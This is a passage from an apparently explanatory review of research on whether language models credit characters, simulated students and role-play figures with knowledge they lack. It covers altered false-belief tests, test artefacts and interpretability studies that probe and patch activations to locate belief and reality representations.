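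Here θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The questions' difficulty for models correlated with their difficulty for people at only 0.13 to 0.39, depending on the exam. Li and colleagues say this is worse than the models' explicit estimates, but the correlations for those estimates averaged 0.13 to 0.41, which is about the same.

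These results show that models find different questions hard than people do. A curse of knowledge would also require a model's own knowledge to influence its estimates. If a model assumed that whatever it finds easy is easy for others, it should rate the questions it gets wrong as harder than those it gets right. Li and colleagues measured the probability that a model rates a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right. The average was 0.56, where 0.5 would mean no relationship, and GPT-5 reached 0.67. Most models therefore seem to make little use of their own success when they estimate difficulty.

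Knowledge could still have influenced the estimates, because every model could see the correct answer when it made them. Seeing the answer might make all questions look easy, including those the model would have got wrong. Comparing estimates made with and without the answer would test this directly.

### Answering as someone who does not know

Li and colleagues also had the models answer the questions themselves while playing a weak, average or strong student. Playing a weak student usually changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and lowered it in only 47 of the 84 combinations of model and exam. In this role, GPT-5 dropped from 92.4% to 91.4% on SAT maths, while GPT-4.1 improved from 88.8% to 91.5% on the verbal questions. A model that gets over 90% right while playing a weak student is clearly leaking its own knowledge, as it does when a character it plays reveals a hidden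 fact. However, the prompts gave little detail about what a weak student can do, so the number of mistakes to make was left to the models.

None of these roles reliably improved the models' difficulty estimates on its own, but averaging the estimates over all the roles raised GPT-5's average correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues think averaging merely cancels out random variation.

More detailed role-play has produced better results. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated classrooms answering 631 questions from a national US maths assessment. They assigned each simulated student one of four levels, using the assessment's descriptions of what students at each level can do. The share of simulated students who answered a question correctly correlated with the real share at up to 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12.

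Models that were weaker at maths often gave better predictions. Gemma 2 9B, which could solve 72% of the questions, reached a correlation of 0.74 for grade 12, while Qwen2.5-32B, which could solve 93%, reached 0.51. A model that makes mistakes has less knowledge to suppress, so its success may partly reflect mistakes that happen to resemble those of students. The correlation also doesn't measure how many questions the simulated students got right overall, so these classrooms could be useful for ranking questions even if their weak students knew too much.

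Teachers also train with simulated pupils, which must keep a misconception throughout a conversation. Suppose a pupil's profile says that she always takes the smaller digit from the larger. She should work out 52 − 17 as 45. If she gives the correct answer, 35, the model has used knowledge that the pupil shouldn't have. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, examined 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils that contained at least one departure from the profile. Knowledge or methods beyond the profile accounted for 66.9% of the departures in a subtraction task, 55.4% in a science task and 36.5% in an addition task.

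Xu and colleagues then took cases in which GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much competence and put the teacher's last question to it again. The table shows the percentage of replies that departed from the profile:

| What came before the teacher's question | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7 | 21.6 |
| The earlier conversation, included in the instructions | 90.0 | 47.1 |
| The earlier conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3 | 37.3 |
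| A new version of the conversation with fresh replies from the pupil | 70.0 | 33.3 |

These figures measure how often a known error comes back, not how common such errors are. Even so, tests that ask isolated questions would underestimate the problem in these cases. In Zhang's role-play scenes, by contrast, a few added exchanges hardly changed the leakage of unheard speech. A teacher's questions may have more effect because they push the pupil towards the right answer. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) describes simulated students that respond to any hint of correction by dropping the misconception and working out the answer from the model's own knowledge. Real pupils also learn from corrections, but not every time.

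As with KaBLE, part of the problem may be a trained habit of giving correct answers. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a "competence paradox", in which a capable model's reasoning and helpfulness override the instruction to act as a learner with gaps in knowledge. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, however, Ross and Andreas (2025) trained models on artificial examples of faulty reasoning and found that they became better at producing the wrong answer that a given misconception leads to.

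Models without instruction training also portray the people they simulate as too knowledgeable. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), they reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them. The paper proposes that a second model estimate how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, and accept replies that use the fact at only that rate. This would require the kind of estimate that the models in the exam study made poorly.

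## Altered versions of classic tests and the direction of the errors they expose

When a simulated pupil solves a problem she should get wrong, the model has leaked its own knowledge. Some of the best-known failures of language models on theory-of-mind tests look similar, but in most of them the model underestimates what the character knows. Ullman produced these failures by altering two stories that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had handled correctly, one about a mislabelled bag of popcorn and one about a cat that moves while John is at school. In most of his versions the character knows the truth, so a model that attributed its own knowledge to everyone would answer correctly.

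### Eight altered stories

Ullman gave GPT-3.5 two sentences to complete about each story. One is about what the character believes. The other is about what Sam, who is delighted to have found the bag, loves eating, or about where John or Mark will look for the cat. The table shows the probability, in per cent, that GPT-3.5 would complete each sentence with the wrong answer, which is "chocolate" in the first four stories and the cat's original place in the others.

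| Alteration | What the character knows | Belief | Food or search | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam can see the popcorn | 95 | 36 | Ignorance error |
| Sam cannot read the label | Nothing about the contents | 98 | 78 | Leak of the label's text |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes the friend | The bag holds popcorn | 97 | 81 | Ignorance error |
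| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | The bag holds popcorn | 87 | 63 | Ignorance error |
| Both of the cat's hiding places are transparent | John can see the cat in the box | 94 | 90 | Ignorance error |
| The cat sits on the basket and then on the box, and John looks around | John can see the cat on the box | 97 | 74 | Ignorance error |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat to the box | John has heard about the move and believes it | 97 | 94 | Ignorance error |
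| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark put the cat in the box | 99 | 54 | Ignorance error |

In all eight stories, GPT-3.5 completed the belief sentence with the answer that was right before the alteration. Seven of these answers are ignorance errors. Model A from the first section, which always names the real location or contents, would get those seven right, while model B, which always names the original location or the label, would get them wrong. These failures therefore can't come from GPT-3.5 projecting its knowledge of the popcorn or the cat's location.

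The story about the unreadable label is the exception. Sam can neither see into the bag nor read the word on it, so the answer is a leak: it credits her with information that only the model has. The models in Zhang's role-play scenes similarly passed on Spanish conversations to characters who knew no Spanish. But "chocolate" is also the standard answer to this type of story, and a sentence that begins "She believes that the bag is full of" is hard to finish in a way that says Sam has no idea. The same habit that caused the other seven errors could easily have caused this one.

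Ullman suggests that a model trained on many stories of this kind may have learned that people look for things in the wrong place, and may apply this to anyone in the story, including Mark. He also found that the model's answers depended strongly on whether the character read the label at the end of the story.

Some of the altered stories are less clear than they first appear. The cat stories all keep a sentence stating that the returning character doesn't know what happened while he was away. In the phone version, this conflicts with the rest of the text, because Mark has told John what he is going to do. The version with transparent containers doesn't mention that John looks at them. However, GPT-3.5 still failed when Ullman added that John looked around carefully, and when the cat's tail stuck out of an opaque box. The story in which Sam filled the bag herself has neither problem, because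 she knows what she put in it.

The exact percentages should carry little weight. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 correctly favoured popcorn as the food Sam loves, but an accidental double space in the prompt made chocolate more likely. The results also come from only one model and one version of each alteration.

### A familiar pattern or a missing inference

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, applied Ullman's alterations more systematically as part of a six-task evaluation. When the mislabelled container was transparent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered only 18.8% of the items correctly. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models have some theory-of-mind abilities, but that these are far from robust.

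When a model wrongly treats an agent as ignorant of what is in a transparent container, it may be repeating the usual answer, or it may have missed an inference that human readers make without noticing. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to separate these explanations by changing the story in small steps. In their example, Anna is delighted to find a container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to choose which of the two she loves eating. If the container is transparent, the answer is ice cream, but a reader has to infer that the contents are visible, that Anna looks at the container when she reads its label, and that she recognises what she sees. Each edit states one of these inferences explicitly.

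Pi and colleagues tested 14 scenarios and sampled 20 answers to each. These are the percentages of correct answers, where guessing would score 50:

| Text of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22.1 | 20.4 |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 18.6 | 20.0 |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 18.9 | 20.4 |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 32.9 | 36.1 |
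| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.1 | 40.4 |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54.3 | 89.6 |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | not tested | 27.1 |
| She reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | not tested | 55.7 |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so a poor grasp of transparency is unlikely to have caused the errors. Stating that Anna looks at the container helped somewhat, but both models still chose the label more often than the contents. GPT-4 reached 90% accuracy only when the text also stated that she recognises what is inside. Accuracy rose in 13 of the 14 scenarios, so the gain doesn't come from a few odd items.

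The last two rows are controls for other explanations of that jump. GPT-4 stayed at 27% with a sentence of almost the same length about recognising the label, so the extra text between the label and the answer does not seem to explain the jump. "Visualises what is inside" refers to Anna's mind and to the contents, as the added sentence does, but it raised accuracy to only 56%. This second control is weaker, because a person can visualise something without seeing it, and Anna might picture jam.

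GPT-4 could therefore use the fact that Anna recognises the contents, but usually didn't infer it from her looking at them. Jeon and Lee found a similar effect for the opposite error, with leaks becoming rarer after they added a phrase such as "Liam does not know that" to the text. In both experiments, the text described what the character perceived, and the model did better once it also stated what the character consequently knew. A model that doesn't make this inference itself may instead answer with a misleading label, which produces an ignorance error, or with a moved object's real location, which produces a leak. The two studies used different models and stories, so this common explanation is plausible but untested.

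Pi and colleagues argue that models do more than match familiar stories. Their edits made the text no more similar to Kosinski's originals, so a model that relied only on resemblance would not have improved. A missing inference is also enough to explain why the scores started so far below 50%. If the model doesn't infer that Anna has recognised the ice cream, the only information it has about her is that she has read "jam".

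This explanation fits less well when Sam fills the bag herself or Mark moves the cat, because they know the truth from their own actions without having to recognise anything. A habit of giving the standard answer is a more plausible explanation in those cases, but Pi and colleagues tested only transparent containers. They also didn't test a version in which someone else recognises the contents and Anna sees only the label. Such a version would show whether the model uses the added words as information about Anna or just gives more weight to the ice cream because they mention it.

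### The faux pas test and the default of ignorance

If a test only asks about characters who don't know something, a model can pass by always assuming ignorance. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in a test of social blunders. In one of its stories, Jill has just bought curtains for her new house. Her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The main question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer is no, as it is for every story in the test.

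GPT-4 scored clearly below people on this test and GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong, while Meta's LLaMA2-70B beat the human participants and made no errors in 14 of its 15 runs. A model said that the character knew, which would be a leak, in only 2 of 349 responses. Almost all the other errors were replies that the story didn't give enough information to tell, which are neither leaks nor ignorance errors. Someone who saw only the scores could mistake the GPT models' errors for leaks, because the model knows about the curtains and Lisa doesn't.

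Strachan and colleagues considered three reasons for these replies. The models might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, they might find several explanations but be unable to rank them, or they might rank one highest but not commit to it. When the researchers then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered every question correctly and GPT-3.5 improved a great deal, which supports the third reason. Strachan and colleagues suspect that the caution comes from training meant to stop models from making things up, though they did not test this.

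The reworded question had the same weakness as the original, since "more likely that she didn't know" was always correct. So the researchers wrote six new stories in three variants. In one, the remark suggests that the speaker didn't know, in another that the speaker did, and in a neutral one, neither. A respondent who always assumed the speaker didn't know would answer all three the same way.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both chose "didn't know" more often when the remark suggested ignorance than when it was neutral, and "knew" more often when it suggested knowledge. GPT-4 was unsure in 42 of 90 responses to the neutral variant, where being unsure is reasonable, but in only 6 of 90 when the remark suggested ignorance. LLaMA2-70B didn't distinguish the neutral variant from the one that implied knowledge, so its excellent score on the original test may reflect a bias towards attributing ignorance. However,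 its answers were not completely fixed, since it chose "didn't know" more often when the remark suggested ignorance than when it was neutral. The evidence that it treated the neutral and knowledge variants alike is also weak, with a Bayes factor of 0.56, where 1 would favour neither conclusion.

Answers to another question fit the idea of a bias better. The table gives the percentage of responses stating that someone in the story had said something they should not have said:

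| | Speaker seems not to know | Neutral | Speaker seems to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 19 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 15 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 71 | 88 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

LLaMA2-70B found a blunder in every story, including those without one. On a test made up entirely of blunders, that looks like perfect understanding.

### Artefacts that can imitate a leak

Answers that do credit a character with the model's knowledge can also have causes unrelated to the character. Hu and colleagues discuss several features of test items that let a model be right or wrong for reasons other than its theory of mind. Those that can imitate a leak call for different controls:

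| Artefact | How it imitates a leak | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Last-mentioned location | The object's real location comes last in the story, and the model repeats it | Have someone move a different object last, so that the last location is wrong |
| Word overlap | The option that credits the character with the fact shares more words with the text | Give all options similar overlap, and reuse them in a true-belief control |
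| Typical location | Someone moves a fork from the bedroom to the kitchen, and the model answers "kitchen" because forks are usually there | Swap the two locations |
| Memorised story | The familiar answer happens to be something the character can't know, as with the label Sam cannot read | Write stories with a new structure, and test models that were fixed before the test came out |
| Ambiguous wording | The text leaves open what the character perceived, or the question could be about the facts | State the character's access, and keep only items on which people agree |

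Strachan and colleagues used the first of these controls in their own false-belief task. In the control stories, the second character leaves the hidden object where it is and moves something else. A model that repeats the last location will be wrong, while a model that attributes its own knowledge to everyone will be right. All three models scored close to the maximum. But the original location is the correct answer in both versions, so model B would also pass, and the test still needs a true-belief control.

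Swapping and matching control for preferences for particular words or places. Pi and colleagues swapped the contents and the label in their stories, so a general preference for ice cream over jam can't explain their results. The two-option question in FANToM lacks such matching.

Memorisation is harder to rule out. Strachan and colleagues wrote new false-belief stories with the same logic as the published ones, and the models did almost equally well on them. This excludes memory of the exact wording, but a model that has learned the structure of the task would also do well. Ullman's alterations target the structure, but developers can train later models on published alterations, so he chose not to supply a larger set or a program to generate one. Hu and colleagues recommend open models whose parameters stay fixed, because companies may keep updating the models they offer online, and a model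 that fails a test one month may pass it later without having learned anything more general.

Wording can also lead models to treat an informed character as ignorant. Hu and colleagues cite an item by Shapira and colleagues in which a hard drive holds audio files but is labelled "video files". The text calls the label confusing, and then the character's boss tells her to ignore it because the drive contains audio. She should believe her boss, but the word "confusingly" may lead a reader to expect someone in the story to be confused. A child watching puppets act out the scene doesn't get this kind of hint. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training models to be cooperative makes them pay too much attention to the false label, since people normally mention things because they matter.

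### What a failure on an altered story is evidence of

Hu, Ullman and colleagues write the two meanings of "having" theory of mind as formulas. Suppose people observe an action A and infer a mental state M by a computation f, while a model produces its answer M′ by a computation f′. The model has theory of mind in the first sense if its answers match people's (M = M′), and in the second if its computation matches theirs (f = f′).

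They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which a child or animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. If it reaches for its own forehead, researchers take this as a sign that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot would pass. Its success wouldn't show that it recognises itself, or that the test is worthless for children. Model B is similar because it gives the same answers as people on every false-belief story without considering anyone's beliefs.

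Predicting whether a model will leak in a different setting requires some idea of how it produces its answers. If a model avoids leaks in the cat story by giving a standard answer, its perfect score does not predict what it will do in a role-play scene or a long conversation. Altered stories are useful because people and models that agreed on the originals may disagree on the altered versions, which would show that f and f′ differ.

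Altered tests don't show why models do worse on them than on the originals. Hu and colleagues argue that alterations make a task harder in ways that have little to do with beliefs, such as requiring a respondent to reason about transparent materials, follow more characters or remember a longer text. Developmental psychologists have had the same debate about children, who show some understanding of other minds earlier when the task is simpler. People also find the altered stories difficult. Strachan and colleagues gave versions of Ullman's alterations to 757 participants, who failed on half of the alterations. The models did significantly worse than people, as Hu and colleagues point out, but the assumption that nobody with theory of mind would fail on these stories was wrong.

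Hu and colleagues therefore recommend that experimenters state what else a task demands, test those demands separately and measure human performance. They make an exception for models that will deal with users where a mistake could cause harm. A developer may reasonably want such a model to cope with any complication, whatever the cause of its failures.

Several arguments still support treating fragility as a sign that the ability is missing. Ullman accepts that a model may fail because it understands the scene poorly, for example by confusing "in" and "on", but he considers it simplest to conclude that GPT-3.5 had learned nothing like theory of mind. He also argues that because people readily see minds where there are none, researchers should start from a strong presumption that models lack the ability. Pi and colleagues find that extra demands can hide what a model is able to do, but they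 also argue that inferring that someone who looks at a thing recognises it is a central part of theory of mind. If they are right, failing to make this inference counts against a model's theory of mind.

Their point is persuasive for transparent containers. A model that doesn't infer that people recognise what they look at will misjudge what they know, whether or not that inference counts as theory of mind. The model's error on the question about Mark is also hard to explain by extra demands, because the question introduces no new materials and asks only about the person who moved the cat. The statement that Mark doesn't know what happened while he was away may have misled the model, though it doesn't cover what he did before leaving.

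Ullman would remain doubtful even if a later model passed every altered test. He argues that people judge minds partly by how behaviour is produced, so nobody needs to return a greeting that is only a recording triggered by a motion sensor. On this view, the tests can be valid for children and still provide little evidence about a model that has learned from vastly more text. Correct answers alone could not refute this position, because it concerns the computation that produces them. Evidence about that computation has to come partly from the model's internal states, and Hu and colleagues warn that interpreting those states also requires deciding first what would count as theory of mind.

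## How models represent belief and reality internally

A model that wrongly says John will look for the cat in the box may not represent his belief that the cat is still in the basket, or it may represent that belief but give the cat's real location anyway. Both faults produce the same answer, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the model, which researchers can get from open-weight models.

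A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers, called activations, that it revises in a series of layers. Components called attention heads bring information from earlier words to later ones.

Probing means reading a value from a model's activations. Researchers run the model on many stories, record the activations and train a simple classifier to predict something about each story, such as whether a character would agree with a statement. If the classifier also works on new stories, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it when it answers. To find out, researchers intervene on the activations, often by copying some of them from the model's run on one input into its run on another, and check whether the answer changes as expected.

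### Probes for belief and reality

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, probed the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. A statement about the pitcher follows, and the classifiers predict whether it is true in reality and whether it is true from Noor's point of view:

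| Statement | Noor sees the swap | True in reality | True for Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | Yes | No | No |
| The pitcher contains almond milk | No | Yes | No |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No | Yes |

Classifiers could predict what was true in reality from many heads. For Noor's point of view, most heads gave results no better than guessing, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80%. Such a classifier can only add up separate signals. The kind of milk in the statement is enough to predict the third column, but the last column depends on the combination of the milk and the swap, and no weighted sum of the two gives the right answer in all four rows. The activations of the middle-layer heads must therefore already combine the two to some extent.

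When asked about such stories, Mistral correctly answered 95% of questions about true beliefs but only 33% of questions about false ones. Its activations therefore seem to have contained the character's belief more often than its answers reflected it, although the probes and the questions used different prompts.

Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations of the most informative heads in various directions while the model answered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Mistral. The last column is the share of scenarios in which the model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly.

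| Direction of the push | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Statement is true for the character | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Statement is false in reality | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| True for the character and false in reality | 85 | 66 | 58 |

Strengthening the representation of the character's point of view did not help on its own. Accuracy on false beliefs rose only when the intervention also weakened the representation of reality, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the signal for reality may otherwise overpower the one for belief. With this method, Mistral almost doubled the share of scenarios in which it got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right. DeepSeek-7B gained 27 points on false beliefs but lost 10 on true ones, and its share with both right rose only from 37% to 38%, so the intervention mostly replaced its leaks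 with ignorance errors.

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the probing to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. The classifiers could predict what was actually true from the earliest layers, with 95% accuracy even in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. They could predict the character's belief only from the middle layers onwards, with accuracy of about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B, compared with 50% for guessing. Control classifiers trained on shuffled labels scored no better than chance.

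They also changed the wording of the prompts. Accuracy on the character's belief generally fell when they added ten random tokens (words or parts of words) or an irrelevant second statement, and even when they specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, which should have made the task clearer. Stating the character's initial belief raised this accuracy. Accuracy on reality stayed high throughout and was still around 95% with the irrelevant statement.

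Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models represent reality robustly but represent other people's beliefs in a brittle way. The comparison isn't quite fair, because predicting beliefs is the harder task. The coworker makes the swap in both versions of Noor's story, so a classifier could predict what is true just by detecting whether the statement matches the last change. To predict Noor's belief, it must also use whether she saw the swap. Some of the brittleness may come from this extra step rather than from how models represent beliefs.

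Their interventions provide better evidence that models have information they don't use. They computed the average difference between a model's activations for contrasting answers, then added this difference while the model answered new questions. Llama-2-13B-chat's accuracy rose from 84% to 97% on questions about true beliefs and from 56% to 94% on questions about false ones. The added difference was the same for every story, so it could not have supplied information about what a particular character had seen. The model must have gotten that information by processing the story itself.

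Models that take video as well as text show a similar pattern. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that simple classifiers can use the activations of LLaVA-Next-Video to distinguish a character's belief from the all-knowing view.

### How a model looks up what a character knows

Probes show where information is, but not how the model gets from a story to an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and found similar results in two other models. Their stories have two characters who each fill an opaque container. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what Bob believes the bottle contains. According to their account, it finds the answer like this:

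1. The model marks Bob, the bottle and the beer as the first character, object and drink. It marks Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second.
2. It copies the marks for Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", which binds the three together. It does the same for Carla, the cup and the word "coffee".
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their marks to the end of the prompt, where it will produce the answer.
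4. Attention heads use these marks to find the drink with matching ones, and retrieve the information that it is the first drink.
5. The model uses this position to retrieve the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call this kind of retrieval a lookback, because the model stores information at an earlier word and returns to it when a later word makes it relevant.

The researchers tested the last step of this account with an intervention. The model reads a story in which beer comes first and coffee second, and the correct answer is "coffee". A second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so that the answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the end of the prompt from the second story into the run on the first. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so those activations already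 contained the word. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. These activations must have represented "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was reading.

If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, no drink has the marks of both Bob and the cup, and the prompt tells models to answer "unknown" when a character is unaware of something. But if the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer should be "coffee". The model then creates another mark at the sentence about visibility. At later words, it uses this mark to retrieve information about Carla, which lets it answer based on what she did. Prakash and colleagues think this information is Carla's own mark as the second character, but stories with only two characters can't confirm it.

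They located this step by copying activations from a story in which Bob can observe Carla into one in which he can't. Copying only the visibility sentence's activations in layers 10 to 23 made the model treat Bob as informed. Copying only the question and answer activations had the same effect after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, they had to copy both, which suggests that the model looks back at the visibility sentence in those layers.

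On this account, the model stores who did what and who could see whom, then works out Bob's beliefs when a question requires it. It may not keep a record of those beliefs while it reads. A leak could therefore occur even though the information needed for the right answer is still available.

Each experiment used 80 samples that the model had answered correctly, so the experiments don't show what happens during a leak. In the basic stories, a container's contents never change, so a character who misses something has no belief about it rather than a false one. The contents do change in BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story, and Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears there.

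### Separate parts for the value and the perspective

When the contents do change, a model has two possible answers and must choose between what the character believes and what is true. Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han study this choice in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, published in July 2026. Their text provides both answers: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes one of three sentences:

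| Sentence to complete | Perspective | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anna thinks the cup is | Anna's belief | Blue |
| In fact the cup is | Reality | Red |
| The cup is | None named | Red |

Models completed the last sentence with the real colour in 75% to 100% of cases. This is correct, because "the cup is" describes the cup itself, but it shows that models default to reality when the sentence doesn't refer to Anna's view.

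Steele and colleagues searched for the parts of the activations that control these answers. Their procedure finds a small part that, when copied into another run, changes the answer to that of the run it was copied from. For example, one text says that Anna believes the cup is blue, and another says that she believes it is red. Copying this part from the second run into the first changes the answer from blue to red. They call this part the value slot.

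The slot stores a colour in much the same way whether the colour is real or only believed. A part of the slot found with questions about Anna's belief was 89% to 95% as effective at changing answers about reality. A part found with questions about reality was at least 85% as effective at changing answers about her belief, with the lowest value in OLMo-2-7B. Both effects should have been small if the slot also recorded whose colour it held.

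A different part of the activations, at the end of the question, determines whether the model answers with belief or reality. Researchers call this part the router. To test it, they copied a small part of the activations from a text about another object in another colour, such as someone's belief that a lamp is green, into the sentence "The cup is". The answer changed from red to blue but never to green, so the copied part carried the perspective but not the colour.

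The opposite change also worked. With a part copied from a text about a real colour, the model completed "Anna thinks the cup is" with "red". The intervention caused this leak, as the text about Anna's belief was unchanged and the model had been able to answer correctly. Both changes worked on all 90 test items in each of three models, from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The routers for belief and reality are largely separate, since using one in place of the other gave at most 28% of the effect.

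The colour in the slot can come from a belief stated in the text or from one the model derives from what a character saw. In the two-painter test described earlier, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. When the text stated a belief directly, adding a sentence about who saw what left the answer unchanged in 95% to 100% of cases. Yet a slot found with one kind of belief also worked on the other, with 74% to 97% of its usual effect in models without instruction training. Steele and colleagues suggest that for derived beliefs, the lookback identified by Prakash and colleagues supplies the colour.

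### Does the model really use these parts?

A search over activations can find a part that changes the answer even though the model does not normally rely on it. To check for this, Steele and colleagues removed the router from ordinary runs without copying anything in. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on questions about belief and from 100% to 2% on questions about reality. The answers moved towards the other perspective. For example, the model answered with the real colour when the belief router was removed. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar, though it answered only 60% of the belief questions correctly before the removal.

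This is good evidence that the models use the router, but another check failed in the Qwen models. Copying a belief router into a question that already asks about belief should change nothing, yet it sometimes disrupted the correct answer. The researchers think this happened because the copied activations differed slightly from those the model normally produces.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations could tell perfectly whether a colour word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. But changing the representation of this label had about the same effect on answers about belief as on answers about reality. Probing alone would therefore have been misleading, because a classifier can read information that doesn't determine the model's answer.

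The experiments used a few short templates, with 72 to 96 test items for most results. The main finding about the slot also held when materials replaced colours. The models had 7 or 14 billion parameters, and those without instruction training needed worked examples to answer questions about reality. In a longer story where the model must infer what Carol saw, it could fail at a step before the router.

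Steele and colleagues chose models with at least 7 billion parameters because smaller ones could not do the two-painter test reliably. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed and three with 7 billion passed. Qwen is the only family with a model in both groups, so for the other families the effect of size is hard to separate from differences in training. Performance also depends on the prompt. With four worked examples, Qwen2.5-3B scored 87% whichever painter acted first, but it still could not keep a stated belief apart from a conflicting reality when given the same kind of help.

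### Facts that the model has to recall

The story about the cup mentions both colours, but when a user or character is wrong about a fact the model learned in training, the text may contain only the mistaken belief. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied this case using an AI agent system that designed and ran the experiments. In one example, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, although it is in New Jersey. A model can leak its knowledge by giving New Jersey as James's belief, or it can wrongly give Los Angeles as the real location.

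Researchers found that Pythia-1B uses different attention heads to answer questions about what a person believes and questions about the facts. Switching off one head reduced accuracy on beliefs from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts stayed at 71%. Switching off the heads for facts reduced accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%. The model's general ability to predict text barely changed in either case.

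This supports the idea that models process the two perspectives separately, but the head for beliefs may just be copying a location from the text. Los Angeles is the only location there, so copying it would give the right answer about James without representing his belief. Steele and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model scored 94% on a belief question when the text contained only one possible answer, but 28% when it also contained the real colour. Copying would also explain why Pythia-1B could answer belief questions early in training but became good at factual ones only later.

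Wang and colleagues also used the heads to correct errors. They used a classifier to identify the type of question from the model's activations, then strengthened the matching heads. In one example, the speaker believed hydrogen had atomic number 3. When asked what the speaker thought, one model gave the true number, 1, but it answered 3 after the belief head was strengthened. Across all the questions, the method produced a net gain of 8.8 percentage points for Pythia-1B, compared with 3.1 for a hint in the prompt. The gain was only 3.5 points for Pythia-2.8B, the largest model they corrected.

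### What this suggests about leaks

If larger models work in a similar way, leaks could have at least two internal causes. The model may fail to derive the character's belief from what the character saw, leaving it with no correct belief to report. Or the character's belief may be available, but the model reports the actual state of the world instead. This is an inference, because the interventions mostly explain correct answers or errors that the researchers caused.

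A harder version of the colour test gives the clearest evidence of the second cause. Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model must say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training was right only 9% of the time and usually gave the real colour. When the prompt split the question into two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, accuracy rose to at least 99%. Steele and colleagues treat this result as preliminary.

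The default to reality also suggests that leaks should be more common when a question doesn't mention anyone's perspective. The SimpleToM results fit this, since models answered questions about awareness much better than questions about what a character would do next. But a prompt that mentions awareness may help the model both work out what the character saw and select the character's view, so an improvement alone doesn't show which step had failed.

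The two-colour experiments are less informative about leaks where the character has no belief to report. In Zhang's role-play scenes, Mira did not hear where the glove was and has no false belief about it. Selecting her perspective would not give the model a different location to report, so it would have to recognise that she doesn't know and have her say so. Prakash and colleagues studied models that correctly answered "unknown" in such cases, but did not study how a model might fail to do so.

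Researchers could separate the two causes by intervening on stories where a model leaks without any interference. If copying in the belief router corrected the answer, the model must have had the character's belief available. If it didn't, the model more likely failed to work out what the character saw or believed.

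## Model size

Larger models leak less on some tests and more on others. In the two-painter test, models with about 3 billion parameters failed and models with 7 billion passed. But in role-play, leaks increased with model size over part of the size range in two model families. More capable models also aren't always better at judging what others know. For example, GPT-5 ranked the difficulty of maths questions less accurately than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

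### One set of stories, 41 models

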